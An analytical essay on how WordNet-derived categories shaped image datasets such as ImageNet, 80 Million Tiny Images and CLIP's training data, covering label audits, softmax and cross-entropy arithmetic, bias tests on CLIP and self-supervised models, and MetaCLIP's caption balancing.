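Crawford and Paglen use JAFFE, a Japanese dataset of facial expressions, to explain training sets. Michael Lyons, who created JAFFE with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, objected in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) that they had misunderstood it. He says the three researchers took the photographs to test a model of how people perceive facial expressions, and did not intend them for training software to recognise emotions. The researchers described the expressions as posed and never claimed that these revealed what the women in the photographs felt. No algorithm was trained for the article that came with the dataset, and the article reported no recognition rates.

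Lyons also argues that Crawford and Paglen treat photographs of volunteers, taken in a laboratory with their consent and on stated terms, as the same kind of thing as pictures collected in bulk from the web. The women in JAFFE had agreed to non-commercial scientific use of their photographs. Crawford and Paglen exhibited the women's faces at art shows in Milan and Paris, and Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, adds that they did so without asking or informing the dataset's creators. A photograph of the exhibits that clearly showed one woman's face was on sale at Getty Images until Lyons had it removed. He calls this a double standard because Crawford and Paglen's essay criticizes researchers for using pictures of unsuspecting people.

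Lyons has a personal stake in the dispute, which he discloses, but his account of why he made JAFFE is more reliable than an outsider's guess. The charge about consent is also serious. Neither point justifies ImageNet's person categories, and Lyons himself calls some of those labels "bizarre and demeaning". He also accepts that JAFFE became a training set after a computer-vision researcher, Zhengyou Zhang, heard him speak and proposed a collaboration. Other researchers then used it to compare algorithms. A file distributed with JAFFE warned users about the labels, but Lyons doubts that many of the engineers who used the pictures had thought much about the psychology of emotion. His correction therefore makes JAFFE a better example of what happened to WordNet, whose categories were also made for one purpose and reused for another.

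### The "WordNet effect" and 80 Million Tiny Images

*Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) uses the term "WordNet effect" for the way image datasets inherit WordNet's faults. The worst case it describes is 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University created in 2006, before ImageNet existed.

The method was like ImageNet's, except that no workers checked the pictures. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman sent nouns from WordNet to image search engines and stored the results as colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A noun's presence in WordNet was enough to make it a label for whatever the search engines returned. *80 million tiny images* describes 79,302,017 pictures, each "loosely labeled" with one of 75,062 nouns. Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 25 percent of the pictures in a category were likely to be correct.

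Prabhu and Birhane found that the nouns included ethnic slurs. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with a notorious slur for Black people, and others with "child molester" or "rape suspect". A filter like ImageNet's would at least have removed the words that WordNet's definitions mark as slurs. This comparison suggests that even a crude filter helps, although ImageNet's let many offensive categories through.

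The creators withdrew the dataset at the end of June 2020, after the news site The Register contacted MIT about Prabhu and Birhane's findings. In a letter quoted by The Next Web (2020), they apologized and explained that the derogatory categories were "a consequence of the automated data collection procedure that relied on nouns from WordNet". They doubted that anyone could check 80 million pictures by hand, especially since many were too small for people to recognize, and they asked other researchers to delete their copies. Fox News quoted the letter's figure of 53,464 nouns, much lower than the figure in the original paper.

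The creators' explanation is accurate, but it does not excuse them. It may have been impossible to check 80 million pictures, but they could have checked 53,464 or even 75,062 words. At five seconds per word, one person could read the longer list in about 104 hours and recognize many slurs without looking at any pictures.

Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), credits the audit with the withdrawal of Tiny Images. But the withdrawal did not remove data that others had already taken from it, including the widely used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. Prabhu and Birhane also found that ML-Images, a dataset of about 18 million pictures from the Chinese company Tencent, still had at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had rejected, among them "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

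### The 1,000 categories that most researchers used

Most work with ImageNet never involved the person subtree. It used a subset of 1,000 categories, including only three kinds of people, which the annual ImageNet competition made the standard test for image classifiers. It is therefore fair to object that Roulette's insults do not reflect how models behaved in most of the research that made ImageNet famous. The objection is weaker for models trained on the full dataset, which was available for a decade. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that 24 of 65 models in a popular library had used its 2011 version.

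People do appear in the smaller subset, usually without a label of their own. Luccioni and Crawford report that at least one face is visible in 17 percent of its pictures. In categories such as "bikini", Prabhu and Birhane found pictures of women on beaches taken without their consent. These pictures violate the women's privacy, but that is a different problem from a label that carries an inherited value judgment.

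The subset also inherited faults unrelated to people. More than a quarter of its categories are wild animals, and its builders consulted no wildlife experts. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 specialists with at least graduate-level training in the animals concerned to examine these 269 categories and the 13,450 pictures used to test classifiers on them. When several specialists judged the same picture, the majority decided, and ties kept the existing label.

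The specialists found that 12.3 percent of the pictures had the wrong label. They considered 11.5 percent of the categories unclear and found that 11.9 percent overlapped with another category. Some of these problems came from WordNet. One synset combines "hognose snake" and "sand viper", which are different snakes. Another, "tusker", means an elephant with long tusks and overlaps with the category "African elephant", since most tuskers are African elephants. The competition's organizers did not allow any category to be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. That rule could prevent only the overlaps that the hierarchy recorded, which may be why the list includes both "meerkat" and "mongoose", although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose.

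Other errors arose when people searched for pictures and checked them. Of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered species, only two were correct. Almost all the rest showed pet ferrets indoors. Of the "kit fox" pictures, 92 percent were wrong, mostly because they showed the young of other foxes, which people also call kits. Half of the "leaf beetle" pictures were wrong, and many of those showed ladybirds or other beetles sitting on leaves. The definitions were sound in these cases, but the people who wrote the captions and the workers who checked the pictures understood the names differently.

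These results look very different from the 99.7 percent accuracy that Deng and colleagues reported in 2009. The two checks covered different pictures, since the earlier one sampled 80 synsets at each level of the mammal and vehicle branches. The choice of judges probably mattered too. Deng and colleagues used an independent group but do not describe its members as experts, and someone who cannot tell a pet ferret from a black-footed ferret will approve the same mistakes the original workers did.

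The animal categories also reflect what is familiar in the United States and Europe. There are about sixty species of eagle, but only the bald eagle, the American national bird, has a category. All the pictures labelled "jay" show jays, but 62 percent show the blue jay, one of 49 species worldwide. For five kinds of fish, 61.6 percent of the pictures include a person, often an angler holding up the catch. As with Bahamians, the pictures people choose to take and share came to represent the whole category.

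Luccioni and Rolnick paid their specialists about $50 an hour, and the whole check cost nearly $10,000. The check was possible because zoologists largely agree on what a black-footed ferret is and can often identify one from a photograph, whereas no specialist could do the same for "snob" or "loser".

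## What training does with labels

A zoologist can correct the label on a picture of a pet ferret, but a training procedure uses whatever label it is given. Two short formulas describe how most image classifiers learn from labels, and they are enough to answer some questions about inherited categories without any experiment. We need evidence to determine how much of a model's prejudice comes from its labels and how much from its pictures.

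### From scores to an answer

A classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, which respond to things such as colours, textures and shapes. It then uses the features to compute a score for each label. In the notation of *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), the score for label *c* is

$$F_c(X) = \langle a_c,\, h(\Theta; X) \rangle$$

where *X* is the picture, *h*(Θ; *X*) is its features, and Θ stands for the adjustable numbers that produce them. Each label has its own list of weights, *a_c*. The angle brackets mean that the program multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the products. All the labels therefore share one set of features. When developers adapt a model to a new task, they often keep the features and throw the old weights away, so a label can vanish from the list after it has helped to shape the features.

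A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here *z_i* is the score for label *i*, *e* is about 2.718, and the sum runs over every label on the list.

Suppose the list is "criminal", "person" and "animal", and a photograph of a ten-year-old gets scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. Raising *e* to those powers gives 2.72, 2.23 and 1.22. Dividing each by their sum, 6.17, gives "criminal" about 44 percent, "person" 36 percent and "animal" 20 percent. The program answers "criminal", although by its own figures that label is more likely to be wrong than right.

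Now the developer adds "child" to the list, and it scores 2.0. The total rises to 13.55, "child" gets about 55 percent, and "criminal" drops to about 20 percent. The photograph and its features have not changed, and the ratio of "criminal" to "person" is still about 1.22 to 1. If someone deleted "child", "criminal" would rank first again.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If every score in the example were ten points lower, the probabilities would not change, so a picture that fits all the labels badly can produce the same confident answer as one that fits a label well. Unless developers add a "none of these" label or tell the program not to answer below some threshold, it always picks a label. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a test that uses this property. The models had to match random ImageNet pictures,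 most of them of animals or objects, with either "Male" or "Female". Models that had learned from raw web data chose "Male" markedly more often.

### What the training procedure rewards

During training, a second formula, cross-entropy, measures how far the model is from the dataset's label *y*:

$$L = -\ln p_y$$

If the dataset labels the ten-year-old "criminal" and the model gives that label a probability of 44 percent, the loss *L* is 0.82. At 99 percent it would be 0.01, and at 1 percent it would be 4.6. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The size of the push on each score is the difference between the model's probability and the target, which is 1 for the dataset's label and 0 for all others. In the three-label example, the score for "criminal" gets an upward push of 0.56, while "person" and "animal" get downward pushes of 0.36 and 0.20.

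This calculation does not use the meaning of the word "criminal". Changing the category's name to "friend" or "category 1" would leave every number the same. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, describes ordinary labels as "arbitrarily encoded discrete category labels". A classifier of this kind cannot learn that a label is an insult, because nothing in its training distinguishes an insult from the name of a dog breed.

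The model also cannot learn that a label is a guess. A worker may be certain about "whippet" and guessing about "kleptomaniac", but both labels get a target of 1 in the formula. A developer could instead use the share of workers who voted yes as the target, which would at least record their doubt.

The formula also omits the hierarchy. Plain softmax treats "first offender" and "bad person" as two unrelated categories, so the link between them has no effect on training unless the developer uses it, for instance by merging narrow categories into broad ones. A person who looks up the label afterwards will still find the link. This limits what one can infer about a model from the worst parts of WordNet's hierarchy. For example, WordNet places "bisexual" under "sensualist", but a model could learn from both categories without learning that link.

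The loss falls whenever the model finds a feature that separates the labels, even if that feature isn't part of the concept. For example, the model may identify beekeepers by the bees in the image, and other labels by a costume or a studio background.

### Accuracy on labels that a photograph cannot show

The classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on 143 person categories is a small test of this last point. They trained it from scratch with cross-entropy loss, using only categories that were not subcategories of one another in WordNet. They thought that categories people can easily picture might be easier to learn because they correspond to something visible, or that hard-to-picture categories might be easier because search engines had filled them with near-identical stereotypes.

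Raters scored each category from 1 to 5 for how easily it called up a mental image, and categories above the dividing line of 4 counted as easily pictured. The classifier was more accurate on these, by about 11 percentage points on average. But the correlation between rating and accuracy was only 0.23, so the ratings account for about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy. The accuracy figures also imply that only about 38 of the 143 categories were above the line. Most of the categories the classifier learned to tell apart, far better than chance, were therefore ones that people struggle to picture.

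"Black belt" had a rating of 4.4 and an accuracy of 92 percent. "Ancient", the category full of artifacts, had nearly the same accuracy but a rating of only 2.5. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would think both were good visual categories. Low accuracy can be misleading too. The pictures for "conversational partner" were labeled correctly, since they did show people in conversation, but they varied so much that the classifier's accuracy was only 20.5 percent.

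These results do not support a general rule that vague categories are easy to learn because they are stereotyped. But the usual test would not expose a case like "ancient", because the test pictures came from the same searches as the training pictures and had the same peculiarities. Finding out whether a classifier had learned "Bahamian" as "person in costume" would require testing it on Bahamians in ordinary clothes. Yang and colleagues did not run such a test or measure which parts of a picture the classifier relied on.

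### The "child" label in OpenAI's test of CLIP

Radford and colleagues gave CLIP 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a face dataset designed to be balanced by age, gender and race, and a list of 21 possible labels. Fourteen labels combined FairFace's seven race categories with men and women, three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). Young people received the crime-related and non-human labels most often, so the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again.

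| Age of person | Crime-related or non-human label, original list | Same, with "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding one label cut the harmful labels given to children aged 3 to 9 by seven-eighths. A new label can only take answers away from the existing ones, so harmful labels could not have become more common. The experiment was needed to find out how many answers the new label would take, and whether it would take them from "thief" or only from the race and gender labels.

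*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper from OpenAI, calls the choice and wording of categories "class design" and argues that it can be a key factor in how a model's biases appear. The table supports this claim for children but points the other way for adults. Better lists can fix errors caused by a missing category, but the adults already had a label that fitted them. The "child" label did not help them, and from 9 to 19 percent still got a crime-related or non-human label.

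CLIP lets any developer put "gorilla" and "thief" on the same list as "Latino woman" without training anything. Few people would make such a list, but Radford and colleagues mention a shop that wants to pick out shoplifters as a plausible case. A label's wording also affects the result, unlike in an ordinary classifier, because CLIP computes the label's score from the phrase itself. Replacing "criminal" with "offender" could change who receives the label.

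The figures by race are hard to interpret. CLIP gave non-human labels to 14.4 percent of the Black faces and to less than 8 percent of every other group, which repeats an old racist insult. But it gave crime-related labels most often to White faces (24.9 percent), followed by Indian (24.4), Middle Eastern (19.7) and Black faces (16.4). East Asian faces had the lowest rate, 1.3 percent. One possible reason is that captions seldom mention that a person is white, so a label containing "white" scores poorly even when it is correct, and a wrong label is more likely to win. In a separate test of race classification, CLIP was right about 58.3 percent of White faces and 91.3 percent of the others. If this is what happened, the crime figures partly reflect how poorly the correct labels scored.

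Later reruns with other models reproduced part of the result. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) used the same labels on a smaller version of CLIP, which gave non-human labels to less than 1 percent of faces. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) tested two of its own models on FairFace and a second set of faces, UTKFace. No group received non-human labels more than 0.1 percent of the time, but one model gave a crime-related label to a significant share of people, and the other was often worse. *DataComp* tested the two kinds of harmful label on separate lists, but this cannot explain the low non-human rate, because a shorter list gives each remaining label a better chance of being chosen. The high rate of non-human labels for Black faces therefore seems to be a fault of the 2021 model and not of CLIP-style models in general, while the crime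 labels are a more persistent problem. These reruns did not test the effect of adding "child" to the list.

Berg and colleagues also kept the list fixed and changed how the model processed the label phrases to reduce gender bias. Wherever the crime-label rate for an ethnic group had been above 1 percent, it fell by 43 to 96 percent. The list and the model's learned associations can each change the answer substantially.

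### Other effects of changing only the list

In tests with less social content, Radford and colleagues showed how much CLIP's results depend on the labels it can choose from. CLIP chose the right description for 91.8 percent of 515 surveillance camera images when it had at least six options. When the researchers added a description that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a lot with a white car, accuracy fell to 51.1 percent, and CLIP chose the added description 40.7 percent of the time. In another test, it named 59.2 percent of celebrities correctly from a list of 100 names but 43.3 percent from a list of 1,000.

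The threshold for showing a label also affects which associations users see. The researchers gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. When they counted only labels with a probability of at least 4 percent, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5 percent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A user who saw only the top label would have missed these associations, even though they were already in the model.

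### Coarse and fine labels

All of these tests changed the list after training. To find out how labels affect the features, researchers have to change the labels before training and keep the pictures the same. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, did this with the 1.2 million pictures in the 1,000-category subset. They used WordNet's hierarchy to merge categories into broader ones, so that breeds of dog might become "dog", and trained a separate network on each version of the labels, from 918 categories down to nine. They then adapted each network to new tasks, such as finding objects and recognizing scenes.

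Merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 127 broad ones did surprisingly little damage. On a standard object-detection test, the network trained with all 1,000 labels scored 58.3 out of 100, the one trained with 127 scored 55.5, and one not trained on ImageNet scored 41.3. The broad labels kept more than four-fifths of the benefit on that test. On scene recognition, the scores were 52.2, 48.7 and 35.7, in the same order. On two of the tasks, networks trained with 918 and 753 categories did slightly better than the one trained with all 1,000.

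The networks also learned distinctions that were not in their labels. After training on the 127 broad labels, a network could group pictures by their original narrow categories, with accuracy about 15 percent lower than a network trained on those categories. For example, it could match macaques with other macaques after learning only a broader label for monkeys. If the same is true of pictures of people, a developer who merges "snob" into "person" but keeps the photographs may still get a network whose features separate the "snobs" from everyone else.

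Huh and colleagues then asked whether a network trained only on narrow categories also learns the broad ones above them. It did for mammals, birds and fruit, whose members look alike, but not for tools or home appliances. The members of a broad category such as "bad person" don't look alike, so it seems more like "tool" than "bird", and a network is unlikely to discover it by itself.

Later work suggests that labels matter more, at least for fine distinctions. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reports that a network trained only on 11 very broad ImageNet labels learned worse features for telling the 1,000 categories apart than a network that used no labels. Combining the two methods worked best. With the combined method, the picture rated most similar to a given one belonged to the same category 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent without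 labels.

*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) reports that training a network on the narrowest labels in the full ImageNet gave the best results when researchers then adapted it to the 1,000-category task. The paper argues mathematically that, under certain assumptions about the data, broad labels teach a network only the common features of a category, because those are enough to get the answer right. Narrow labels also teach it rarer features, which help with difficult pictures that lack the common ones. In practice, the benefit also depended on a meaningful label hierarchy and a good match between the original labels and the new task.

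The disagreement with Huh and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they used only AlexNet, a now very old network design, and their detection test had only 20 kinds of object. The later studies tested 1,000 categories, many of them closely related, and narrow labels matter more when the new task needs narrow distinctions. By the same reasoning, a list that divides one group of people finely and another coarsely might lead a model to learn more detail about the first group. That is speculation, because these experiments measured accuracy on objects, animals and scenes, not social bias.

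### Bias in models that never saw a label

The strongest evidence against blaming labels comes from models that learn without them. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) examined two such models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, both trained on the 1,000-category ImageNet subset with the labels removed. iGPT learned by predicting the next pixel in a picture, while SimCLRv2 learned to recognize that two altered copies, for example with different cropping and colours, came from the same picture.

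Steed and Caliskan adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people associate two groups with two ideas. A model has no reaction time, so they measured how similar its features were for different pictures. For a picture *w* and two sets of pictures *A* and *B*, such as careers and family life, they computed

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

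where the cosine is a measure of similarity that is highest when two lists of features point in the same direction. They then took the average of *s* for pictures of men, subtracted the average for pictures of women, and divided by the standard deviation. A positive result means that the model places men closer to careers, and women closer to family, than the reverse.

The result was 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2, both statistically significant. Both models also placed Black people closer to weapons and White people closer to tools. In iGPT, but not in SimCLRv2, lighter skin and thinner bodies were closer to pleasant pictures. At least one model matched a known human bias in eight of 15 tests, including a harmless preference for flowers over insects.

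Steed and Caliskan accepted results that chance would produce up to 10 percent of the time, and they counted a test if either model passed it, so two or three of the 15 could have passed by chance. The other seven tests, on subjects such as age, disability and sexuality, had no significant results, but most used fewer than ten pictures of each group, which is too few to rule out a bias. The general test of race and pleasantness slightly favoured African Americans, but with six pictures per group this means little. The career result is much firmer because its test used 40 pictures each of men and women and the result appeared in both models.

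*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) concludes that the choice of class labels cannot explain such biases, because the models never used the labels. That conclusion is too strong, because WordNet's nouns had already shaped the choice of pictures. Still, only three of the dataset's 1,000 categories describe people, so the models probably learned most of their associations about people from pictures collected for other things. For example, pictures collected for "suit" or "necktie" can lead a model to link men to office work, even if no category expresses a judgment about men.

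### Bias and the choice of captioned data

CLIP and its successors are a useful comparison because they are trained without a fixed list of labels. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 such models. The models used 26 training datasets and 55 designs, and the largest model was about 50 times the size of the smallest. In 79 percent of the 3,406 results, the association had the same direction as in people.

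The choice of training data predicted the strength of the bias better than anything else the researchers examined. Model design, model size and the number of training pictures had no significant effect. Models trained on the CC12M dataset were among the least biased, and the researchers suspect this is partly because its makers replaced people's names in the captions with a general word for "person". That resembles merging narrow labels into a broad one, but the researchers did not test its effect separately. The datasets also differ in their pictures, their captions and how both were selected, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

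Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, reached a similar result with 194 models and a different measure. They measured accuracy on the group of pictures that a model handles worst, typically those where a misleading cue points to the wrong answer. On a test with several misleading cues at once, the correlation between model size and performance was only 0.05, compared with 0.68 on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The size and quality of the training data were more consistent predictors. Carefully selected datasets improved results by up to 25 percent. Ghate and colleagues, however, found more bias in models that used heavily filtered data. These findings can both be true, because a filter that removes bad captions may help a model ignore a misleading background but keep, or even favour, pictures that show one group of people more pleasantly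 than another.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) link captions to bias more directly in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used automatic methods to find nearly 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web pictures and to estimate each person's gender. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and counted how often pictures with each word in the caption showed women and how often they showed men. Then they measured whether models associated the same words with women or men.

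If captions with "sailor" mostly accompany pictures of men, the model will usually associate "sailor" with men too. A straight-line fit from the counts of these pairings explained between 57 and 71 percent of the variation in gender associations in CLIP models, depending on the test pictures, and about 64 percent in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers could not establish the same relation for race, because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not white.

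In this collection, people who appeared to be Middle Eastern turned up with crime-related words roughly three times as often as their overall share would predict, and Black people about one and a half times as often. White people turned up with them 22 percent less often than expected. This makes it seem even more likely that the label list produced the high crime-label rate for White faces in the 2021 CLIP test, although OpenAI had trained that model on a different collection.

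### Dividing the blame

A classifier with a fixed list can assign a person only the labels on that list. When several labels compete, the list also strongly affects how often the classifier chooses each one, as the fall from 35.0 to 4.3 percent for young children shows. Developers can take full responsibility for the list because they can change it in minutes.

The associations in the features depend much more on pictures and captions than on labels. Models form these associations without labels, and in models that learn from captions, the associations closely match the contents of the data. The figure of 60 to 70 percent from Girrbach and colleagues describes how well one kind of count predicts gender associations. It does not divide responsibility between captions and labels, because the remainder includes indirect links between words and any exaggeration that training adds. The two causes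 are also not fully separate, since a caption is a kind of label written by someone who was not building a dataset.

To estimate more cleanly how judgmental labels affect a model's features, researchers would need to apply the method of Huh and colleagues to photographs of people. They would train one model on photographs with ImageNet's original person labels, another on the same photographs with only neutral labels, and a third with no labels, then give all three the association tests. The difference between the first two models' results would be the effect of the judgmental labels. The existing evidence suggests that this effect would be smaller than that of changing the photographs, but none of these studies measured it. Deleting "criminal" from a classifier's list therefore ensures that the classifier will not return that word, but does not guarantee that the label has no influence on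 a hiring tool that someone else builds on the same features.

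## How old category lists select data for newer models

A model that learns from captions or plain text has no fixed list of labels for developers to edit, but they still have to choose its training data because the web has far more than they can use. Many rely on categories created for another purpose, drawing on WordNet's synsets, ImageNet's photographs or a scheme modelled on the Dewey Decimal Classification. These categories make some pictures and pages more common in the training data and others rarer, without labelling anyone.

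### The concept list behind CLIP

OpenAI collected CLIP's 400 million captioned pictures by searching for 500,000 words and phrases. Radford and colleagues described this list in a few sentences, but OpenAI did not release the dataset. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the list in four parts from that description and published a method for using it, called MetaCLIP.

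| Source | Entries | Rule for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 86,654 | All English synsets |
| English Wikipedia, single words | 251,465 | At least 100 occurrences |
| English Wikipedia, word pairs | 100,646 | The two words occur together far more often than chance would predict |
| English Wikipedia, article titles | 61,235 | Enough page views |

WordNet supplies about 17 percent of the entries. Each entry is only a string of letters, without WordNet's definition or its place in the hierarchy, so if "first offender" is on the list, nothing connects it with "bad person". The list therefore loses the judgments that ImageNet took from WordNet's hierarchy but keeps WordNet's vocabulary, including its insults. OpenAI added only the synsets that were not already on the list, and a word like "thief" would be there anyway because Wikipedia surely uses it more than 100 times. Deleting WordNet's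 entries would mainly remove words and phrases that are rare on Wikipedia.

The MetaCLIP program compares every English caption with the list and records each entry it finds, on average 3.5 per matching caption. If a caption matches nothing, the program discards it along with its picture. This left Xu and colleagues with 1.6 billion pairs, about half of the English total. The discarded captions include strings of digits such as dates and file numbers. Because the list contains "the", "of" and "1", an ordinary English sentence nearly always matches something, so matching removes junk text more than it removes particular subjects.

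### How balancing favours rare words

A few entries account for most of the matches. Only 16,000 of the 500,000 occur in more than 20,000 captions each, but they produce about 95 percent of the 5.6 billion matches. Another 114,000 entries match no caption at all. To stop the common words from dominating, MetaCLIP limits how many captions each entry can select. If *n_i* captions contain entry *i*, the entry selects each of them with probability

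$$p_i = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{n_i}\right)$$

where *t* is a threshold. OpenAI's limit was 20,000, and Meta later used 170,000 to build a set of 2.5 billion pairs.

With a threshold of 170,000, an entry with 1.7 million matches selects each caption with probability 170,000 ÷ 1,700,000 = 0.1, so it selects about 170,000 of them. An entry with 5,000 matches is below the threshold, so it selects all 5,000. The common entry matches 340 times as many captions as the rare one but selects about 34 times as many.

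Most captions contain several entries, and one selection is enough to keep a caption. The chance of keeping it is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

If a caption contains two entries that each give it a 0.1 chance of being kept, its overall chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If it also contains the entry with 5,000 matches, the program always keeps it.

Balancing can nearly eliminate a subject that is missing from the list. In the data of Xu and colleagues, "photo" occurs in 54 million captions and "of" in 120 million. With the lower threshold of 20,000, a caption that reads "photo of" followed by an unlisted name has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being kept. If the name were on the list as a rare entry, the program would keep every such caption.

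Capping each entry at 20,000 selections raises the rare entries' share from about 5 percent of the matches to more than 40 percent of the selections. The 16,000 common entries can account for about 320 million selections, while the rare ones keep all of their roughly 250 million matches.

The same arithmetic applies to words for people. "Black" is among the twenty most frequent entries, with 33 million matches, and the program counts a match whether the caption describes a Black woman or black shoes. Through that entry, it selects only about one in 1,650 matching captions. If a rare racial slur were on the list, the program would select every caption that contained it, so the slur would become more common relative to "Black". This follows from the formula, but other words in the same captions would weaken the effect, and Xu and colleagues do not give counts for slurs.

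With the model and the amount of training held constant, a model trained on unselected English pairs classified 57.4 percent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. Matching against the list raised this to 60.8 percent, and balancing raised it to 65.5 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for OpenAI's own data. The list includes all of ImageNet's categories, so part of the gain may come from choosing captions that contain the words in the test. The comparison with OpenAI's data is fairer because OpenAI's list included the synsets too.

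The list CLIP uses to select data carries human assumptions, because lexicographers and Wikipedia's editors wrote it. Xu and colleagues describe CLIP's approach as "minimizing explicit/implicit priors from humans", which is true only of the program that applies the list. The method's real advantage is that anyone can read the list and count what each entry selected.

### Other routes from the list to a dataset

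Other datasets depend on CLIP's list without using it directly. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that LAION, the collection in which Girrbach and colleagues counted people, used OpenAI's CLIP model as a filter, keeping a picture only if CLIP rated its caption a good match. CLIP learned to rate matches from data that the 500,000 searches had selected. If it learned little about a subject because the subject's name was not on the list, the filter may discard good pictures of that subject, even though LAION's own rules do not mention WordNet.

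A concept list can also control machine-written data. In *SynthCLIP* (2024), a language model writes captions for one listed concept at a time. A caption for "bird" may also mention a tree, and such mentions make "tree" too common. *SynthCLIP* corrects this with MetaCLIP's matching and balancing. A subject missing from the list appears only if the language model happens to mention it in a caption for a listed concept, whereas captions collected from the web can also include it by chance.

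WordNet sometimes serves only to identify words that mean the same thing. *Concept Aware Batch Sampling* (Ghosh, 2026) used synsets and a language model's measure of similarity to remove near-identical concepts from a vocabulary. This is close to what Miller designed WordNet for. It carries some risk with words for people, because a synset can contain both a polite word and a rude one, and someone has to decide which one to keep.

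### Wider lists and wider coverage

The original MetaCLIP discarded captions that were not in English. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to captions in other languages. It built a separate list for each language from the same four kinds of source, using WordNets in 31 languages and Wikipedia in 329, so most of the lists come from Wikipedia alone. The program identifies a caption's language before choosing a list so that it doesn't misread words such as "mit", which means "with" in German but can name a university in English.

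The threshold also varies by language, since 170,000 matches would be an enormous number for a language with few captions. Chuang and colleagues calculated the share of English matches that came from rare entries, about 6 percent, and set each language's threshold to give the same share. A small model trained with these separate thresholds reached 64.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 61.1 percent when every language used the English threshold. A small model trained only on English did better, at 67.5 percent. A much larger model reached 81.3 percent with the worldwide data and 80.4 percent with only its English portion.

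These results are the best evidence that a broad list can help people whom a narrow one neglects. With the same number of training examples, a model trained on worldwide data recognized 65.8 percent of landmarks in an international test, compared with 52.8 percent for a model trained on English data. More training raised the worldwide model's score to 69.0 percent. But on Dollar Street, a set of pictures of household items from around the world, both models scored 37.2 percent, and extra training added less than a percentage point. Chuang and colleagues call the overall improvement significant, which is fair for landmarks but not for household items. They also changed the lists and the captions together, so the landmark improvement cannot be attributed to the lists alone.

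*Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes a dataset of 32.7 million pictures, about a twelfth as many as OpenAI used for CLIP. The pictures were gathered using knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them. A model trained on them identified 79.5 percent of pictures in a test with 200 kinds of bird, compared with 51.8 percent for OpenAI's model of the same design. On the ImageNet categories that are not living things, it scored 57.9 percent, five points below OpenAI's model. A selection that favours plants and animals would produce this pattern, though the two datasets differ in other ways too.

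Removing a word from a concept list therefore has different effects from removing it from a classifier's labels. ImageNet's reviewers marked "orphan" as a sensitive category, and nobody loses much if a classifier cannot label a stranger an orphan. But if a developer removes the word from a concept list, the model will train on far fewer captions about orphans, including respectful ones, and may then work less well for a charity searching its own photographs. Slurs are an easier case, though a developer should still check whether removing one would also exclude captions that discuss or condemn it.

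### ImageNet's pictures as seeds

Some newer image models learn without labels or captions, but their developers still use ImageNet to choose the training images. Meta's *DINOv2* (2023) started with a large collection of web images and used smaller seed datasets, including the full ImageNet (ImageNet-22k), as examples of what to look for. A network trained on ImageNet-22k converted every image into a list of features. For each image in the larger seed datasets, the program then retrieved the most similar web images, typically four.

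The finished dataset has 142 million pictures. According to *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), the team chose roughly 100 million of them for their similarity to ImageNet. The paper infers from this method, without a count, that the dataset probably contains very few medical images, because X-rays and scans do not resemble the seeds. DINOv2 still did well on many of the paper's medical tests, so a gap in the training pictures does not always cause an equally large gap in ability.

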